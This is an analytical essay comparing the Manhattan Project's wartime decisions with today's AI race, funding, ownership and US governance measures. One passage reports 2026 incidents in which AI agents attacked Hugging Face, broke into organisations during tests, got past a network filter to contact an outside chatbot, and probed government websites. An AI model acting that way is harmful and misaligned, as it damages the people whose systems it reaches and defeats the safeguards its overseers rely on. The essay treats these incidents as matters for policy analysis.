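Robert S. Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's post, noted that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner, so news about Germany explains his departure better than Groves's remark does. Norris also thinks that Groves accepted Goudsmit's conclusion by early December, sooner than Wellerstein suggests, and tried to limit who heard about it so that the scientists would keep working. Some of the scientists who stayed may never have heard the news that persuaded Rotblat to leave.

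The scientists could all see that Germany was losing the war. Rotblat asked colleagues why they had not left, and most often they told him they were curious to find out whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

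He had to rely on conversations from before his resignation or long afterwards, because he could not discuss the subject in between. People often remember their motives as better than they were, but curiosity is not a very flattering reason for building a bomb, so that answer is fairly believable.

### From Germany to Japan

Officials had talked about bombing Japan well before 1944. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised Groves, discussed where to use the first bomb. Most members favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but the others wanted a target in deep water, where a bomb that failed to explode would be hard to recover. They chose Japan over Germany because they thought the Japanese would learn less from a dud.

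In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that the target "was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani (1995) takes this claim seriously in *“Always” the target?*. In August 1943 the committee still hoped for a bomb by the autumn of 1944 or the start of 1945, when Germany might well have still been fighting. Yet Makhijani found no plans to use one against Germany. The Army also chose to carry the bomb in the B-29, an aircraft it never intended for Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that they might, "after mature consideration", use the bomb against the Japanese.

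In another post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein argues that the 1943 conversation was too loose to prove much. It came at the end of a long meeting about matters such as staffing at Los Alamos, more than two years before a bomb was ready. He also quotes Groves's recollection that Roosevelt asked him in the last days of 1944 whether he could bomb Germany as well as Japan. Roosevelt was worried by the recent German counter-attack in the Battle of the Bulge. Groves answered that it would be very difficult, partly because there were no B-29s in Europe. Groves later said that Roosevelt was "perfectly prepared" to order such an attack, according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn’t Drop*. The evidence for this conversation is Groves's own recollection some twenty years later.

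The choice of the B-29 is also weaker evidence than it looks that the planners had settled on Japan. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, a writer who appears to be Norris says that Norman Ramsey, a physicist working on how to deliver the bomb, recommended the British Lancaster in the autumn of 1943. The Lancaster lacked the range for the Pacific, so Ramsey cannot have thought that Japan was the only possible target. Groves and General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted an American aircraft, and they may have chosen the B-29 more out of national pride than because of the target.

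Japan was probably the more likely target from 1943, though officials had not ruled out Germany. They did not tell the scientists that the target might be Japan. Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg both told Makhijani in 1995 that they had expected the bomb to be used on Germany, and the 1943 minutes astonished Bethe. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that their emphasis "would shift" if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Nobody asked the scientists, many of whom might also have thought the choice of target mattered.

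### Why the work went on

The war with Japan gave officials a new reason to finish the bomb. An invasion might have killed a great many people on both sides, and governments at war do not usually give up a weapon because the enemy lacks one. But many scientists had joined for a different reason, which was to stop Hitler from being the only leader with an atomic bomb.

Officials also worried about how to justify the money. Leo Szilard recalled that when he met James Byrnes in 1945, Byrnes told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this "a terrible reason" for dropping the bomb. Sunk costs, the money a government can no longer recover, should not affect what it does next. A sensible official would have compared the cost of finishing the bomb with the benefits and dangers of having it. By the end of 1944 the remaining cost was fairly small, because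 the Army had built most of the plants.

Byrnes seems to have been more concerned about blame. We should treat Szilard's account of their meeting with some caution, because he disagreed strongly with Byrnes, but Byrnes had expressed a similar worry in writing. On 3 March 1945 he warned Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would not investigate anything else. Secrecy made this worse, because officials had hidden the spending from almost all of Congress and could justify it afterwards only by showing results.

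Nobody had decided in advance what would make the government reconsider the project. Groves assumed that Germany might have a bomb until he had no doubt that it didn't, so for him the original purpose lasted almost until Germany surrendered. The Interim Committee first met after the surrender and discussed how to use the bomb rather than whether to finish it. The Los Alamos staff were racing to assemble the weapons, and the CERN Courier notes that few of them asked whether they should continue.

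The government could have slowed down without abandoning the bomb. According to a comment that appears to be by Norris, on its own schedule DuPont would not have supplied enough plutonium for a test until mid-October 1945, but Groves had the company go faster. Keeping to that schedule would have delayed Trinity by about three months, though the uranium bomb would still have been ready in August.

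A formal review at the end of 1944 might well have approved the same timetable, because Japan was still fighting and some officials already saw the Soviet Union as a future opponent. But the reviewers would have had to state the project's new purpose, and scientists who had joined because of Germany could then have decided whether they supported it.

### Was it reasonable to race?

In 1947 Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing". He could not have known that in August 1939, when he signed the letter to Roosevelt. Ord thinks that racing was a reasonable way to keep Hitler from being the only leader with atomic weapons, even though we now know that Germany did not get close to a working bomb. Otto Frisch similarly defended his own work in Britain, saying that the country was at war, the idea was fairly obvious,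 and some German scientists had probably had it too.

Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wanted a bomb mainly so that Britain could threaten to retaliate. For that purpose, Britain did not need to finish first, and even a modest chance of a German bomb was a good reason to start. Ord admits that racing also led the Germans to speed up slightly, because they saw signs of American work.

However, the scientists can be faulted for urging their governments to race before finding out whether anyone else was racing. Germany decided against a full production effort in 1942, before the Americans had spent most of the money that went into their project. The project's main effect was therefore to bring about nuclear weapons sooner. Without the war, the United States might have taken many more years to build them, since few peacetime governments would have spent so much on an unproven weapon.

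Better intelligence would have helped, but it could not have settled the matter in 1942. A spy who learned of the German army's decision could not have guaranteed that the army would stick to it, especially if it discovered what the Americans were doing. The Allies are easier to criticise for what they did later. They spent nearly two billion dollars on racing Germany but, until late 1943, made little effort to find out how far Germany had got. When the British had a good answer, Groves decided not to rely on it. Ord's defence is convincing for the decision to start, but much less so for the pace of the work in 1944.

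### Races and pauses in AI

Claims about a rival's secret programme can also help an AI company raise money. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a *New Yorker* report about Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. In 2017 he reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things". The officials investigated and found no sign of such a project, and one later called the claim a "sales pitch".

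This account is second-hand, and China could have hidden a programme from American intelligence. But Altman, like Compton in 1942, described a rival's work without good evidence while asking for more support for his own. In 2017, at least, officials checked the claim. Their findings do not show whether China has a crash programme today, so anyone who makes the claim now needs new evidence.

AI developers paused some of their work in 2026 after their own systems behaved dangerously. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment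 and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

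These pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work quickly when something goes wrong. But the companies chose when to stop, and OpenAI also kept the right to decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume. A company that is losing ground to competitors has a strong incentive to decide too early that its safeguards are good enough, so an outside body should check them before training restarts.

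Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this is that one company's pause may achieve little if a less careful rival overtakes it.

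But a company must then judge how far ahead it is. By late 1944 the United States was more than two years ahead of Germany, and Groves still would not count on that lead. An AI developer unsure about its rivals could likewise keep deciding that its lead is too small to pause. To prevent this, it would have to specify beforehand how large a lead is enough, how to measure it, and who outside the company will check the measurement.

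## How far does an AI programme resemble the wartime one?

An AI developer can learn from Groves's refusal to count on his lead only if the AI and wartime programmes are alike in the ways that matter. Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that they mostly are not. They complained that people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI invoke the original's reputation for success without checking whether the conditions that made it succeed still exist. AI has changed a great deal since then, and some of the five differences have held up better than others. Each difference also affects only some of the wartime lessons. For example, a rule for guarding uranium may be useless for software, but managers whom no outsider can question could make the same mistakes in any secret programme.

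### What the programme has to produce

Groves had to deliver a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and after the Trinity test everyone involved knew it worked. Martin and Halina point out that researchers do not even agree on how they would recognise artificial general intelligence. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", illustrates the problem. The order's text, as given in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new name to whatever the law already called AI. Officials then had 60 days to propose a federal definition, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

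Groves could build factories before the research was finished partly because he knew what they had to make. Los Alamos could freeze its bomb designs in early 1945 because any working bomb would do. An AI developer finishes one model and starts on the next, so a government that gave someone Groves's powers until the job was done might never find a clear moment to take them back.

Martin and Halina's further claim that physicists had done the hard science before 1942, leaving mostly engineering, is overstated. In October 1942 the Chicago scientists could estimate the material needed for a bomb only to within a factor of ten, and in 1944 the discovery that reactor plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb upset the whole plan. But the physicists could work out from theory that a bomb was possible and what they needed to measure. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, and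 Martin and Halina expected this to make a crash AI programme a risky investment.

Since then, developers have built far more capable models without such a theory, largely by using more data and computing power. Lacking one has hindered them less than Martin and Halina expected, but it still makes a new model's behaviour hard to predict. The wartime habit of trying several methods at once therefore suits AI fairly well, while Hans Bethe's approach of calculating a danger beforehand is hard to apply.

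### Who pays

An opinion article in Mint calls government control the "single most crucial fact" separating the bomb from AI. The Army paid for the bomb project and owned the result, whereas private companies pay for most AI development.

They are spending a great deal. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Taking American GDP as roughly $32 trillion, their share is

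$725 billion / $32,000 billion ≈ 2.3 per cent

Ord estimates that the bomb project peaked at about 0.4 per cent of GDP in 1944, which would be about $128 billion a year today. The four companies' plans are between five and six times as large relative to the economy. The gap has probably widened since the spring, because Amazon has raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), and Alphabet has raised its own to at least $195 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

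But the two percentages measure different things. The companies' figure includes warehouses and data centres for shopping, advertising and ordinary cloud computing. Some of the construction is abroad, so American GDP is an imperfect basis for comparison. The bomb figure includes wages and running costs, while the companies' capital spending leaves out most researchers' pay and the electricity that runs the machines.

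The companies also expect customers to pay for what they build, and could put many of their data centres to other uses if AI falls short of expectations. Hanford's reactors made plutonium only for the government and earned no revenue. Unlike Groves, technology companies depend on investors, so their spending could fall quickly if those investors lose patience.

Even so, the comparison rules out one of Martin and Halina's five differences. They put the cost of the bomb project at about $30 billion in modern money, and thought the world might invest that much in AI over several decades. The four companies plan to spend about 24 times that amount in one year. If only a tenth of their spending went on AI, it would still be more than twice the cost of the bomb project.

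During the war, only a government would pay for plants on this scale. Anyone who wants the state to run AI development today needs a different argument, such as better protection against spies or priority access to electricity and chips.

### Who owns the work

In 1944 the bomb project's managers could link rival enrichment plants and move people from the plutonium gun to implosion because one organisation controlled all the work. AI developers also pursue rival approaches, but nobody can order Google to hand a promising result to Anthropic. Without central control, companies waste effort repeating one another's work, but no single director can drop a good method for everybody, as Groves did with the centrifuge.

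The economic historian Adam Tooze is more concerned about the owners' motives. In a 2026 column for the *Financial Times*, he argued that the main figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas scientists, soldiers and officials ran the bomb project. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and asked for slower development, people immediately suspected them of seeking regulations that would protect their market position.

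Tooze traces this to the decades after the Cold War, when private companies took over much of the funding of research from the state. Technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. He finds it odd that the Trump administration invokes the Manhattan Project to promote its Genesis Mission, because the wartime project began an era of government-funded university science that the administration strongly opposes.

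Tooze's contrast is clearest for the war years, when DuPont built Hanford for a fee of one dollar, and weaker for the decades that followed. He himself cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of this went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed to keep the money coming. Wartime officials also had interests of their own. James Byrnes owned no part of the bomb, but he worried about what Congress would do if it failed.

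An executive who profits from AI may still be right that it is dangerous. But he has reasons to exaggerate some dangers and play down others, so someone without a stake in the company should check his claims.

### Experts, copies and visibility

By October 1941 most of the country's top physicists were involved in OSRD's work. Martin and Halina add that refugees from Europe had given the United States an unusual concentration of talent, and that the war then made most of it available to the government. AI experts work for competing companies in several countries and can resign. Martin and Halina doubt that a modern state could gather them in one guarded laboratory, because it lacks the influence and cannot expect people to obey.

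The wartime government also depended on outside experts, and many of its own officials knew very little. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant knew enough to question the physicists, and both took part in the committee that supervised Groves. A government with nobody like them has to rely on what developers choose to tell it.

A larger difference is that AI is easier to copy. Stolen model weights are a finished product, whereas a bomb still had to be built from a stolen design. Other advances in AI spread quickly even without theft. The four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI developer's lead might last.

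Governments might still be able to control the hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Sastry and colleagues to treat advanced chips somewhat like uranium, because they are physical objects that few firms can make. Sastry and colleagues admit that chips are harder to detect, since they give off no radiation. Controls on chips may also be less effective once a developer has released a model's weights, a problem with no direct nuclear equivalent.

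Data centres are as hard to hide as Oak Ridge was, and companies usually announce them. But an expert inside Hanford would have recognised a plutonium factory, while a data centre serving an online shop can look much like one training a dangerous model. Most of the researchers Hatz discusses think this would make an AI treaty hard to verify. Baker, one of the exceptions, argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level already managed under nuclear treaties if they focused on chips and governments developed the methods in time.

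An AI developer could hardly hide its programme's existence, as the Manhattan Project did, but it can conceal what an unreleased model can do. Wartime cases in which a finding failed to reach the right people are relevant to this kind of secrecy, because they depended on who was allowed to know what and very little on the physics.

### One customer and a war

The Army was the bomb's only customer, and one person, the president, could decide whether to use it, so Leo Szilard addressed his petition to him. AI companies sell the same model to students, banks and governments, so no single buyer can decide how people use it. These customers also find faults that a secret laboratory might overlook or hide.

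For this reason Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, people disagreed about who should control it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. The comparison describes the everyday spread of AI well, but it is less helpful for a danger that could appear suddenly in one company's most advanced model before anyone has bought it.

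The war also made people accept things that they would resist in peacetime. The Army gave some 3,000 people in Tennessee a few weeks to leave their land. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by the Hindustan Times, 73 per cent of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 71 per cent wanted stricter limits on AI. Officials used the war to justify hiding the bomb's budget from Congress, and would have a much weaker excuse today.

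The last difference Martin and Halina list is the fear of a Nazi bomb, which they thought worries about AI did not match. Many people who work on AI would now disagree, though they don't all fear the same thing. Some fear that China will overtake the United States, which is a reason to work as fast as Groves did. Others fear that the developers, including their own employers, are moving too fast to keep their systems under control.

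### How rivals might react

Germany and Japan learned almost nothing useful about Groves's project, so they had no reason to attack it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think an American crash programme to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be in more danger. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, Nolan (2025) quotes their objection that such a programme assumes "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

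They reason that a rival who expects to lose the race must choose between waiting and interfering. If defeat might mean permanent domination by the winner, or a disaster that kills everyone, waiting looks very dangerous. The rival may then take "hostile countermeasures", and a programme meant to make the United States safer could start a conflict.

They think states could use this threat to restrain one another, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. A state that tries to dominate AI alone can expect "preventive sabotage by rivals", and so has less reason to try. They would combine this threat with efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading and with economic competition. They want research to involve many governments, companies and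 universities.

During the war, the Allies sabotaged Germany's reactor programme by repeatedly attacking the Norwegian plant that supplied its heavy water. The Soviet Union instead spied on the American project and then built its own bomb. A rival can therefore try to catch up rather than submit or attack, and this option is more attractive when the leader's work is easy to copy.

Sabotage would also be hard to use as a deterrent. A rival would have to recognise an attempt at dominance in time, but a military training run might look like a commercial one. If the rival guessed wrong, it could provoke a war over an ordinary product. Chinese leaders would also have much the same reason to attack a private American company as a state programme if they believed the company was about to gain a decisive advantage. A national project would mainly make that belief more likely, because the government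 would have announced its aim.

### What researchers have found in the comparison

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. These writers repeatedly name the same differences, such as the speed of AI research, the role of private companies and the lack of a shared fear like the one that followed Hiroshima. They tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole should not be called an arms race, because AI has so many uses. They disagree about secrecy and about whether inspectors could verify a treaty.

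Few of these works help with how to organise a research programme. Hatz cites three works, including those by Ord and by Katja Grace, on the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. Many of the others deal with later treaties, international inspectors or the safety of nuclear power stations.

Hatz replies to critics such as Martin and Halina that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are very different. Researchers can adapt an idea from nuclear strategy, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did, and they can learn from failures. They can also show that statesmen once seriously considered drastic measures, such as putting all dangerous atomic work under an international body.

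A difference between the two programmes can make a warning from the wartime one stronger. Los Alamos lost secrets despite having a fence and censors, so an AI company with neither has less reason to count on keeping its own.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the comparison altogether, but it does not show that the advice people draw from it is sound. Hatz included only works that made recommendations, so a researcher who studied the bomb project and found nothing useful for AI would not appear in her sample. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work she covers, also note that they have only one case to learn from. A famous precedent can also make a proposal look respectable whether or not it is good.

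### What Washington has set up

The American government has so far left the development of advanced AI to companies. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It created a voluntary scheme for officials to examine powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft gave officials 90 days, which the signed order cut to 30 after companies objected. The National Security Agency will use a secret test to decide which models the scheme covers, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

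On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main terms. Each company promises to monitor its models and ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check these controls, an independent auditor or evaluator will assess them, and a committee of independent directors will receive the results.

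The Accord is not a law. Business Standard notes that it does not establish a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task, according to the announcement quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, is to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It will not do AI research itself.

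Its charter lets it work with other agencies and make recommendations, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will consider, for example, whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that it had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Clayton is a lawyer who used to regulate financial markets, and none of the other members named in the article is a working AI researcher. Roosevelt's Top Policy Group had no working nuclear physicist either, but it supervised a project that employed hundreds of them.

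The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Under the memorandum that created it, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force is to coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend priorities and advise on legislation. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI case and before they bring charges. They can skip this in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. These rules give the task force influence over government lawyers but no new power over companies.

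| Power | Groves | The Accord, the Force and the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing technical methods | Groves and his advisers decided | Each company decides |
| Paying for and owning the plants | The Army | Companies and their investors |
| Getting scarce materials | Priority ratings up to AAA | No such power |
| Inspecting the work | Groves's own officers | Outside auditors, under a voluntary promise |
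| Protecting secrets from foreign spies | Groves's counter-intelligence force | Companies guard them, and the Justice Department can prosecute thieves |

The Justice Department comes closest to a wartime role when it pursues foreign agents who steal or misuse American AI. It can punish a crime but cannot tell a developer what to build or when to stop. For now, states such as California and Illinois set the binding rules on publishing risk assessments and accepting audits.
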